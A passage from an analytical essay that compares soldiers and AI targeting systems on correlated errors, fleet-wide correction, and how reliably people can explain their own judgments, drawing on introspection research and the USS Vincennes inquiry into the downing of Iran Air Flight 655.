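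### When soldiers' errors are linked too

The gunners in this example are also unrealistic, because soldiers in one unit don't make mistakes independently. They hear the same briefing, look down the same road and lose the same night's sleep. Geirhos and colleagues address a smaller version of this problem in experiments. People tire and make more mistakes towards the end, so if everyone sees the pictures in the same order, their errors will coincide on the last ones. The researchers recommend shuffling the order for each participant, but nobody can vary conditions in this way for each soldier in a platoon.

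Similar training can also lead people to make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because the programmers had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

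Klein and colleagues offer a way to put a rough number on this. They prove that when two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time. Suppose that gunners have the 0.331 that Geirhos and colleagues found between people, and an error rate of 2 per cent. If one gunner is wrong about a vehicle, the chance that a second is also wrong is 0.331 + 0.669 × 0.02, or about 34 per cent. With independent gunners it would be 2 per cent, and with two copies of a network that receive the same image, 100 per cent. (The 0.331 comes from strange pictures that people often got wrong, so it may not apply to a task with so few errors.)

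A bad briefing can make large numbers of errors surprisingly common. Suppose that 5 per cent of operations start with a briefing that wrongly puts enemy tanks on a civilian road, and that each gunner then has a 20 per cent chance of error. In other operations his chance is about 1.05 per cent, which keeps the overall average at 2 errors. These figures are invented, but they show how the pattern changes:

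| Hundred decisions made by | Average errors | No errors | Ten or more errors | All hundred wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent gunners | 2 | 13% | 0.003% | practically never |
| Gunners who share briefings | 2 | 33% | 5% | practically never |
| Copies that fail together | 2 | 98% | 2% | 2% |

On these assumptions, soldiers who share briefings are more likely than the copies to make ten or more errors. The important difference is in the worst case. After a bad briefing, about twenty gunners fire at the wrong vehicles and about eighty do not, and a sergeant who hears this disagreement over the radio has a reason to stop the attack. When all the copies fail together, there is no disagreement to alert the sergeant.

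An army might try to restore some disagreement by buying networks from several suppliers. The evidence is not encouraging, though it comes mostly from language models, which do quite different work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

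Using a second copy of the same model as a check is worse still. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents that ran on one model both failed on 36.3 per cent of missions, whereas independent agents with the same failure rates would both have failed on only 14.6 per cent. Running the second agent on a different model reduced the overlap but didn't remove it. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) expresses the loss of independence as an effective number of forecasters. *N* forecasters with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With the measured correlation of 0.679, ten copies are equivalent to 10 / 7.1, or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

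### Correcting the whole fleet

The same uniformity makes faults easier to correct. Once engineers have corrected the weights, they can install them in every munition within reach. An army can't correct a bias in a hundred gunners that way, and the evidence Heller collected suggests that even long training often fails to remove a bias. In a passage Hill quotes, Zerilli and colleagues compare compulsory software upgrades to the continuing education that professionals must take.

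Such corrections can be large. Li and colleagues retrained one of their models on more than 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent on pictures covered with stickers and from 45.2 to 80.6 per cent on mosaics. On undistorted pictures it fell from 99.8 to 99.2 per cent.

Over a long campaign, this could outweigh the danger of simultaneous errors. In a thousand operations, the independent gunners would make about 2,000 errors. If a single fault causes all the network's failures, and engineers repair it completely after the first disaster, the copies would make 100. If there are four faults, each appearing in 0.5 per cent of operations and repaired in the same way, the total would be at most 400. The benefit depends on someone noticing each failure, finding its cause and repairing it without creating another fault. The victims of the first disaster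 gain nothing from the repair, and an enemy who discovers a fault before the engineers do can exploit it against the whole fleet.

Hill could also reply that frequent correction makes the machine less stable, which is one of his objections to AI. A corrected network isn't necessarily more familiar, either. Li and colleagues suspect that their retrained model did so well by using features that people wouldn't. They retrained it only to test whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information, and they don't recommend retraining as a way to make models robust.

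As Wood argues, explanations are useful here mainly to engineers. To fix the fault after the munition strikes an ambulance, they need to know whether the network responded to the snow, the vehicle's outline or a badly labelled training image. This is a reason to require faithful explanations of faults that could recur across a fleet, but not explanations that merely sound like a soldier's.

### What nobody has counted

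How much these differences matter depends on how often soldiers make targeting errors, and Bo points out that statistics on those errors are lacking. Reports of friendly fire don't fill the gap, because they record casualties but not the times soldiers correctly held their fire. Even with such statistics, states would have to decide how many errors are too many. Bo finds no agreement on what error rate would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate. She also cites medical research that found people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from humans.

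A useful study would give gunners and networks the same video and the same time to decide, and count both the civilian vehicles they attack and the military ones they miss. It would also record which gunners and networks got each vehicle wrong. Researchers could then vary the factors thought to affect each group's errors, namely sleep and briefings for the gunners and backgrounds and decoys for the networks. Some of the gunners should come from one platoon and others from different units, to show how much shared training leads gunners to make the same errors.

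Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with tasks hard enough to keep accuracy near 75 per cent and certainly below 90. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a thousand trials would produce only about twenty errors, too few for a reliable κ. But harder tasks would not show how often errors occur in ordinary conditions, so the study would need both hard and ordinary tasks.

Testers have to count situations to estimate the rate of common-cause failures. If copies of a weapon fail together in some situations, ten thousand trucks filmed in one desert by daylight amount to little more than one observation. To be 95 per cent confident that copies fail together in fewer than 2 per cent of situations, testers would need about 150 independently chosen situations with no joint failure (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05). They would also have to choose these situations from the places and seasons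 in which the army will use the weapon, and the army may not know these in advance.

Testing only similar networks would not show why they all misclassify a truck. The truck may be hard to recognise, or the networks may share a fault. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) demonstrates this problem using 57 simple models. When the comparison included only closely related models, the statistical analysis attributed their shared errors to the difficulty of the questions. The shared behaviour became visible only after the researchers added models of other kinds. Gunners would make a good comparison for the networks, because a truck that every network gets wrong and nearly every gunner gets right is good evidence of a fault in the networks.

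If the study found that the gunners' errors were almost as closely linked as the networks', and that officers could predict both equally well, Hill's reply would be much weaker. If the networks failed together in conditions that neither the gunners nor their officers found difficult, there would be good reason to demand more evidence from a weapon's developers than from a soldier's instructors. Bo would still object that recognising vehicles is only part of what the law requires. Someone must also judge whether destroying a correctly identified tank justifies the civilian deaths the attack would cause, and many such judgments have no established correct answers to test against.

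## How well people can report the causes of their own judgments

Most of the replies so far grant that soldiers cannot reliably say what caused their judgments, and argue that this doesn't matter or that machines are worse. Whether soldiers are this unreliable is a question for psychology. Psychologists have shown that people sometimes give false accounts of their reasons, but the parity objection requires that they do so often. A gunner's account of his reasons is still useful if such accounts are wrong one time in twenty, but not if they are wrong half the time.

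### The classic experiments

Much of the doubt about self-knowledge goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviewed earlier research and added a series of small studies. In one of these, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some chosen to prompt a particular answer later. For example, someone who had learned "ocean-moon" might be readier to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The eight cues doubled the frequency of the expected answers on average, from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had given each answer, the students almost never mentioned a word pair, though nearly all of them still remembered nearly all the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

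The experimenters then asked directly whether the word pairs could have had an effect, and about a third of the students said they probably had. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was real awareness. For each expected answer, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced. If students knew what had influenced them, the result should be close to 100 per cent. It ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so some cues worked without anyone reporting them, and students greatly overestimated the influence of others.

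The results also have a milder interpretation. If 10 per cent of students would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of the cued students who gave it did not need the cue. For them, "My mother uses it" may be a complete explanation. For the rest, it may be true but incomplete, because the cue only swayed them towards a brand they already knew. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their subjects may often have been right that something else mattered more than the cue. Similarly, if a gunner is on edge after an attack that week and says he fired because he saw a long gun, his explanation could be true but incomplete.

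Other people in these studies were more plainly mistaken. Fifty-two passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality, and they preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the pair's position, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered, though Nisbett and Wilson admit that some may just have been afraid of looking silly. In another study, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent said that it had lowered at least one of them. Similarly, a soldier might sincerely blame noise or tiredness for a mistake that he would have made anyway.

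Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own responses by asking what would plausibly cause such a response, without looking inward at all. Kovite's condition that people report an influence correctly if it was noticeable and plausible comes from this view. The view also implies that an outsider should be able to explain a person's judgment as well as that person can.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving women a job applicant's file and varying five details: her looks, her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would affect someone. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the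 real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. The readers' reports were much less accurate for three other ratings, with correlations of −0.31 for how much they liked the applicant, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she would be, and 0.11 for how flexible. The outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate as the readers' reports on all three.

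This experiment undermines soldiers' explanations less than it first appears to. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the accurate reports about intelligence to a shared culture that specifies what counts as evidence of it. Armies specify what counts as evidence of a tank much more thoroughly. If Nisbett and Wilson's theory is correct, a gunner who cites tracks and a turret will often be right about why he judged something to be a tank, but any other gunner could have given the same explanation without being there. A board of inquiry would then gain little by asking the gunner who was.

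These results don't show how often people misreport the causes of their judgments in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected mistakes. However, they were not very good at finding such situations, since most of the influences they expected to affect people's judgments had no effect, and many they expected not to matter did.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

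The word-pair study compares groups, so it cannot identify which individual student gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to do this. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each participant saw 15 pairs. With three of these, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected, and then asked why he or she had chosen it. (Strandberg and colleagues later played a similar trick with policy statements.)

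Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at once, or 13 per cent. Even when Petter Johansson and his colleagues counted every form of detection, including claims made in an interview afterwards, the figure was no more than 26 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that Kovite gives. Participants were no better at noticing swaps between faces that looked quite different. Johansson, who led the research, told The Psychologist that the interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but been afraid to say so.

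Some of the reasons participants gave for swapped photographs could not have been true, such as when one who had chosen a blonde woman said she liked dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn, so those participants had kept some trace of their real reason. Three raters, who did not know which photographs had been swapped, found the explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs equally emotional, detailed and confident. A follow-up paper, *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, 2006), compared the wording of the two sets statistically and again found very few differences.

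Because confabulated and truthful explanations are so similar, confidence and detail are poor evidence that a soldier's testimony is accurate. The similarity does not show how often people confabulate, so it does not establish the radical interpretation that Johansson and colleagues mention, that confabulation may be normal and truthful reporting may be what needs proof.

Choosing between two strangers' faces is a matter of taste and has no consequences. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* notes that choice blindness persists in experiments that account for attention and engagement, and that researchers have found it with things other than faces. Even so, a gunner has been taught what to look for, and he will usually remember whether he fired at a truck or a tank.

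Kovite's most extreme example comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. In the best-known case, researchers showed a chicken's foot to the left hemisphere, which controls speech and the right hand. They showed the right hemisphere a snow scene, according to the original report by Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux (Kovite describes it as a snow shovel). From a set of pictures, the patient's right hand picked out a chicken and his left hand a shovel. Asked why, he said the chicken foot went with the chicken, and the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had no access to the snow scene, so he could not report the real reason his left hand chose the shovel.

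This shows that a person can produce a fluent, sincere explanation without any information about the real cause. It provides very little evidence of how often people do so when the two halves of their brain are connected.

### When people's reports are accurate

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) offers a different explanation of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence. Ericsson and Simon argue that information people attend to stays briefly in short-term memory, and they can report it while it is there. Some of it also enters long-term memory, and people may recall it later if asked the right question. But if an experimenter asks about something they never attended to, they have nothing to remember and can only infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon think this happened in the studies that found inaccurate reports.

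Both sides use an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931 as evidence. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually put a cord in motion, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described the solution as taking more than one step did report the hint. Those who didn't report it said the idea had come all at once, so they may have had no intermediate thoughts to remember. But Nisbett and Wilson note that some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and that all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

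People can often explain their judgments better when they are asked better questions. Ericsson and Simon cite a study of learning in which people's descriptions of the rule they followed accounted for more than 90 per cent of their responses. They generally expect the most complete reports from people who think aloud as they work, and fairly good ones from people who answer specific questions immediately afterwards. A vague question at the end of a long session ("How did you do these tasks?") encourages people to guess. So some of what looks like confabulation may result from bad interviewing, and armies could reduce it by questioning a gunner about a particular shot while he still remembers it.

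Nearly half a century later, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured people's self-knowledge much more precisely. In the first part of each main study, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films to watch. The options differed in nine respects, such as the size of the home or the traffic nearby. A person who considers everything can be described by a formula for the value of each option:

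*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Each *x* is how good the option is on one attribute, and each *w* is how much the person cares about that attribute. A computer then finds the weights that best predict the person's choices. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of common shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute, because most people turned out to use a shortcut. After choosing, the participants reported how much weight they thought they had given each attribute.

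The average correlation between reported and fitted attribute weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many participants had relied on a single attribute, which makes an accurate report easy, but without them the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent fully identified their method, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

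Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's test with outsiders. Observers saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for working out how much weight that person gave each factor. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the choosers knew something the observers could not infer. This contradicts the claim that people understand themselves only as an outsider would, at least for this kind of decision. The result also surprised decision scientists. A group of 147 had predicted an average of 0.44 for the studies of homes, and only three of them expected a figure as high as 0.80.

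A student thesis by Farber (2026) found less accuracy. It tested 471 people on choices of foods with nine attributes, and only 12.9 per cent correctly identified the attribute that had mattered most to them, barely better than the 11 per cent expected from random guessing. But each person made just 27 choices, so the estimates of what mattered to them are probably rough, and errors in those estimates would make accurate reports look wrong.

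Morris and colleagues' results are impressive, but their task made self-knowledge easier. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and the nine attributes were in front of them. Nobody tested whether they would notice the effect of something not on the list, such as which home came first. Nisbett and Wilson looked for that kind of influence, so the two sets of findings are compatible. People seem to know fairly well how they weigh the things they are deliberately considering, but to know very little about other influences on their choices.

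The opacity premise is therefore too strong if it means that soldiers generally cannot say why they chose a target. There is good evidence for a weaker version, that a soldier's explanation will tend to leave out whatever he wasn't attending to or wouldn't think relevant. This includes many causes of human error that an investigator would most like to know about, such as a misleading briefing or a recent attack. Self-knowledge also varied greatly among Morris and colleagues' participants, from near perfect to worse than chance. Those who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others, so an army could not identify its most reliable witnesses by asking soldiers how well they know themselves.

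### From the laboratory to a trained gunner

A gunner's months of practice at recognising vehicles may make his explanations worse. People who have practised a task for long enough stop attending to the intermediate steps, and Ericsson and Simon's theory implies that they then have less to report. In one study they cite, people learned pairs of words with the help of an intermediate word, and significantly fewer mentioned that word after ten extra rounds of practice. Ericsson and Simon add that chess grandmasters often do not put into words the information that leads them straight to a move. This is consistent with Peters's suggestion that a snap judgment may follow a rule the gunner once learned consciously, but the gunner may no longer be able to tell whether he is following the rule or responding to something else.

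Gary Klein, a psychologist who interviewed fire commanders about their decisions, argues that experts under pressure recognise a situation as a familiar kind and already know what to do, so they seldom compare options. In his book *Sources of Power* (1998), he describes Michael Riley, an air defence officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester during the 1991 Gulf War. Riley saw a radar contact leave the coast of Kuwait and head for the fleet. American aircraft had been returning along similar routes and looked much the same on his screen, but he was almost immediately convinced, correctly, that this was an Iraqi missile, and he ordered his crew to shoot it down.

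Riley believed he had seen the contact accelerate as it left the coast, but the recordings showed no acceleration. Klein's best explanation is that the missile flew lower than the aircraft did, so the radar first picked it up further out to sea. This made it look unusually fast to someone who had watched many aircraft on the same route. If Klein is right, Riley made an excellent judgment but gave a false account of it. This is only one case, and nobody could test Klein's reconstruction on Riley himself. Still, it suggests that the hidden cause of a judgment can be a skill as well as a bias, and that an army that accepted Riley's account would teach other officers to look for the wrong thing.

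Laboratory versions of the decision to fire give clearer evidence of hidden influences. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Joshua Correll and colleagues had people play a video game in which they had to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones, some black and some white, as fast as they could. Players shot armed black men sooner than armed white men, and took longer to decide not to shoot unarmed black men than unarmed white men. Correll's group later found that police officers showed a similar bias in their speed, but less bias than civilians in their decisions. Training may have made the officers' decisions less biased without removing the influence of race.

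These experiments were designed to measure what affects a decision, not whether players can report it. Few players would say they shot a man "because he was black", but some might be unaware of the influence and others unwilling to admit it. A court would treat these two groups very differently, though it would hear the same words from both. The bias also shows up only as a difference between averages over many trials, so it would be impossible to say that the man's race had caused one particular shot.

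### Forgetting what happened

An investigator may also hear a false account because the soldier misremembers the event, which is a separate problem from confabulation. "He pointed a rifle at me" is a claim about the world, which video footage can confirm or refute. "I fired *because* he pointed a rifle at me" adds a claim about the soldier's mind, which may be false even if the footage shows the rifle. Evidence that stress damages memory therefore bears directly on the first claim but only indirectly on the second.

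Stress can severely impair memory. In a 2004 article in the *International Journal of Law and Psychiatry*, Charles Morgan and colleagues studied 509 American military personnel who were interrogated in a mock prison camp at a survival school. Some interrogations were made more stressful by physical confrontation. A day after leaving the camp, the trainees tried to identify their interrogator. In a live line-up, 62 per cent were correct after the milder interrogation, but only 30 per cent after the more stressful one, although they had spent more than half an hour face to face with him. The gap was similar or larger when they chose from a sheet of photographs, and smaller when they saw the photographs one at a time.

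Lorraine Hope and colleagues (2016), in *Memory and the Operational Witness*, put 76 police officers in pairs for a simulated encounter with an armed man. One officer in each pair carried a weapon and responded as he would on duty, while the other only watched. Afterwards, the officers who had responded recalled fewer correct details of the critical phase than those who had watched, and their higher stress helped to explain the difference. Almost a fifth of all the officers reported that the man had pointed his gun at them, although it stayed in his waistband throughout that phase.

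Those officers may have accurately reported why they fired, even though they were wrong about what the man did. If an officer believed at that moment that the gun was coming up, then "I fired because he was pointing it at me" describes the cause of his decision fairly well, although the man never pointed it. Or the officer may have decided first and formed the memory afterwards, because it made sense of what he had done. Hope's results cannot distinguish these possibilities. The same difficulty arises in real cases, as when crew members of the USS Vincennes remembered a climbing airliner as a descending aircraft.

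For the parity objection, failures of memory are the easier problem. A soldier can wear a camera, just as a munition can keep a log, and both give investigators a record of the scene. The camera would show whether the vehicle had a long gun, but not whether the soldier fired because of it. It might also help him confabulate, because he could pick out a feature from the recording that would have justified the shot.

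### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

Soldiers may be more opaque than people assume. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) suggests that people's sense of understanding how others make decisions is partly an illusion. In three experiments with about 400 online respondents each, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a decision-maker reached a certain kind of judgment. Some were asked about a person and others about an algorithm. Half gave their rating at once, and the other half first had to explain in detail how the decision-maker reached the judgment.

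| Judgment | Person, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| How good a job applicant is | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Whether a scan shows disease | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People felt they understood the judge, recruiter or radiologist much better than the algorithm, but most of this difference disappeared among those who had tried to give an explanation. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion of understanding doctors' decisions in separate experiments with 2,699 participants.

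Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does the same. In a further experiment, they told some respondents that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that people find it very hard. Trying to explain the judge's method lowered the first group's ratings of their own understanding by 1.38 points, but the second group's by only 0.48. People who had less confidence in their own ability to make the judgment therefore overestimated their understanding of the judge much less. The drop in ratings for the algorithm did not differ significantly between the two groups.

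This could explain why an unexplained strike by a machine disturbs people more than an unexplained shot by a soldier, since they can picture themselves as the soldier. It also weakens the reply that human decision-makers are more familiar, because some of that familiarity may be imaginary. But the ratings measure how well people *feel* they understand a process. Hill's version of the reply requires only that people can roughly predict what others will do, and someone can predict a colleague's behaviour well without being able to explain it.

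The experiments also do not show that people and algorithms are equally opaque, although Bonezzi and colleagues describe both as black boxes. If members of the public can't explain how a radiologist reads a scan, another radiologist still might understand it. Like an online respondent imagining himself as a judge, a sergeant who has spent years as a gunner imagines himself in the gunner's place, but he has much better grounds for doing so. Even among the respondents, the recruiter kept a lead of 0.8 points over the algorithm after people had tried to explain both.

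### How to test soldiers' explanations

Psychologists could measure the accuracy of soldiers' explanations directly, by combining Nisbett and Bellows's method with Morris and colleagues'. Gunners would sit in a simulator and decide whether to fire at vehicles in several hundred scenes. A computer would assemble the scenes so that the researchers could vary each feature independently of the rest. Some features would be ones that the army teaches, such as the gun, the turret and the tracks. Others would be influences that a gunner might not think to mention: a briefing that predicts enemy tanks, a misleading early signal, or an ambush in the previous scene. The effect of a feature is then simply

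share of vehicles fired at with it − share fired at without it

with everything else the same on average. If gunners fire at 70 per cent of vehicles after a briefing about tanks and at 55 per cent without one, the briefing has an effect of 15 percentage points.

The simulator would stop after certain shots, and the gunner would say in his own words why he had fired. He would see a list of possible influences only after answering, and would then rate how much each had mattered. The list should include a few that the researchers know had no effect, since people also report influences that did not exist. He would separately answer questions about what the scene had contained, and the researchers could check his answers against the recording to separate errors of memory from errors about reasons. Half of the gunners, unlike Morris and colleagues' participants, should get no warning that they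 will be asked how they decided. Some gunners should do the task after a night without sleep.

The test needs a second group of gunners, who would watch the same scenes, see what the first group decided, and earn a reward for working out which features had influenced each man. If they identified these features as accurately as he did, his testimony would add nothing to what any competent gunner could infer from the recording. Armies would have a good reason to ask him if he did better, as the participants in Morris and colleagues' study did.

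The researchers could run a neural network through the same scenes and score the explanations from a tool such as LIME in the same way. They could also paint out the gun barrel in one scene and see whether the network's decision about that scene changes. They couldn't do this with a gunner, because he would remember the scene. They would have to show the altered version to other gunners, or mix it in among hundreds of similar scenes, and either way they would learn only how much the barrel matters on average. So even a very good experiment could establish how reliable gunners' explanations usually are, but not whether a particular gunner correctly explained a particular shot.

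Given the existing evidence, gunners would most likely report the effect of guns and turrets fairly accurately but miss most of the effect of the briefing. Such explanations would be adequate for judging whether a shot was reasonable, but they would often fail to show why a reasonable gunner made a mistake. If gunners did badly even on guns and turrets, the strong form of the opacity premise would hold. If they reported those effects accurately and also noticed the effect of the briefing, supporters of explainability requirements could point to soldiers as proof that the requirements are not excessive.

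## What investigators learned from people after mistaken attacks

An inquiry into a real attack tests people's explanations less precisely than a simulator would, because nobody can rerun the battle with one detail changed, but it does show whether the explanations were useful. People who argue that a soldier can be held accountable, or that he answers to a command, assume that an army can question him after a mistake, learn from his answers, and then punish him or correct the fault. American investigators had unusually good evidence in the USS Vincennes case because they could check the crew's memories against data the ship had recorded.

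### Flight 655 in memory and on tape

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner with some 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team held a week of hearings, while naval analysts extracted data from the magnetic tapes of Aegis, the ship's combat system.

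The tapes recorded the airliner's position, speed and altitude second by second, along with most of the buttons operators pressed. They show, for example, that one man made more than twenty requests for the system to assign a radar to guide the missiles, while the colleague who had to authorise this kept pressing the wrong buttons.

Two beliefs did much to convince the crew that the aircraft was hostile. They thought it was an F-14 fighter, and they thought it was descending towards them. According to the tapes, it transmitted only a type of code that any aircraft can use, and it climbed steadily until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. Two of the operators remembered its altitude like this:

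| Operator | Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude he remembered (feet) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air tracker | 25 | 12,000 | 8,400 |
| Air controller | 20 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Air controller | 15 | 7,700 | 11,000 |
| Air tracker | 10 | 7,800 | 12,950 |

The air tracker's first altitude figure was too high and his second too low, which made the climbing aircraft appear to be descending. He told the inquiry that he could not get the 7,800 feet out of his mind. The air controller also remembered 7,800 feet, at a distance of six miles. Fogarty found that reading in the data, but it came 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the aircraft was falling into the sea. The controller had remembered a real reading but was wrong about when it occurred, and the tracker may have made the same mistake.

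But faulty memory can't be the whole explanation, because several men testified that the tactical information coordinator, who passed aircraft data to the officers in charge, called out a falling altitude *before* the captain fired. The crew's statements differed so much from the tapes that Fogarty sent for a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator was so sure he was watching an F-14 that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack ("scenario fulfillment"). Fogarty also thought that the coordinator might have called out only the distance, which really was falling, and that others might have mistaken it for the altitude. Or the coordinator might have misread his display and confused the two numbers.

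A later study, *The Vicennes incident*, examines another possibility, that someone mixed up two track numbers, the labels that the computers give to aircraft. The Vincennes first reported Flight 655 as track 4474, then as 4131. A few minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than a hundred miles away. The tapes show that an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the ship fired its missiles. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered Flight 655 at 445 and 450 knots, when its actual speed was about 380. The similarity may be a coincidence. Fogarty concluded that the data link between the ships had not confused the two tracks, but a person could still have looked up the wrong number.

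These explanations call for different remedies. If stress distorted the coordinator's perception, the navy should select and train people differently. If he only read out distances, it should make operators name the quantity they are reporting, and if somebody used an old track number, it should change how ships reuse numbers. Investigators could not tell from the coordinator's testimony which explanation was right, because he sincerely believed he had seen the altitude fall. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the inquiry. He called the reports of a descent by far the most puzzling mistake and acknowledged that the investigators had never satisfactorily reconciled them with the data.

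The crew's account also misled their government. On the day of the attack, the Vincennes reported an F-14 at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. Crowe initially told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's report contradicted him on both points. The naval analysts had established from the tapes by 8 July, within five days of the attack, that the aircraft had been climbing.

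### What only the crew could supply

The tapes could not have explained the first mistake on their own, because they contain no sign of an F-14. The man responsible for identifying aircraft told the inquiry that he had briefly seen a military code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. The code had appeared on a separate indicator, whose readings did not always reach the main system. Fogarty then knew what to look for in the tapes, which showed that the man had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Unless he adjusted the indicator by hand, it kept picking up signals from around the airfield while the airliner flew away. A military aircraft on the ground had probably sent the code, and the atmospheric conditions that day could have carried it to the ship.

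The man could report the code, but he could not have known that it came from another aircraft. Fogarty needed both his testimony and the tapes to find the likely cause, and recommended that the navy look for a way to make the indicator follow the selected aircraft. People who value a soldier's answers hope they will help investigators find causes and recommend changes, as this man's did.

Testimony was also the only direct evidence of what the two most important men had been looking at, because the analysts could not recover the console actions of Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, or of his air defence adviser. Rogers said that he left the altitude readout to operators who were better trained to use it. His adviser had accepted the reports of a descent without checking them, although the console in front of him would have shown a climb. He explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything,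 because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Kovite observes that people tend to explain themselves in ways that make them look good, so the adviser's unflattering explanation gives some reason to believe it.

Fogarty recommended taking radio duties away from the adviser's position, strengthening the air-defence position below it, and studying whether altitude could be added to the large screens, which couldn't show it at the time. Investigators could see that someone should have checked the coordinator's wrong figures without knowing why the coordinator had called them out.

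Rogers gave sixteen reasons for firing. Some were true, such as that the aircraft was approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. Others, including that it was descending, were false reports from his crew. His superiors disagreed about which reason had mattered most. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, though he admitted that nobody could be sure. Rogers described it as one piece of information among many. After a week of hearings and more than 300 exhibits, the investigators knew what Rogers had believed, but they did not know which of those beliefs had made him fire.

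Which of the sixteen beliefs was decisive hardly mattered for judging him, because if he reasonably held all of them, he had good grounds to fire. It would matter to anyone who wanted to predict what he would do if the next unidentified aircraft were reported as climbing.

Others had judged the same aircraft correctly. An officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged this by raising his hand. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, operators saw the aircraft climb, and their captain decided it was not a threat. Two of the operators said they had identified it as a civilian flight and told the officer in charge of their operations room. He did not remember hearing this, which shows that it can be hard to establish afterwards who told whom, even when people get the answer right.

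### The girls in Kunar

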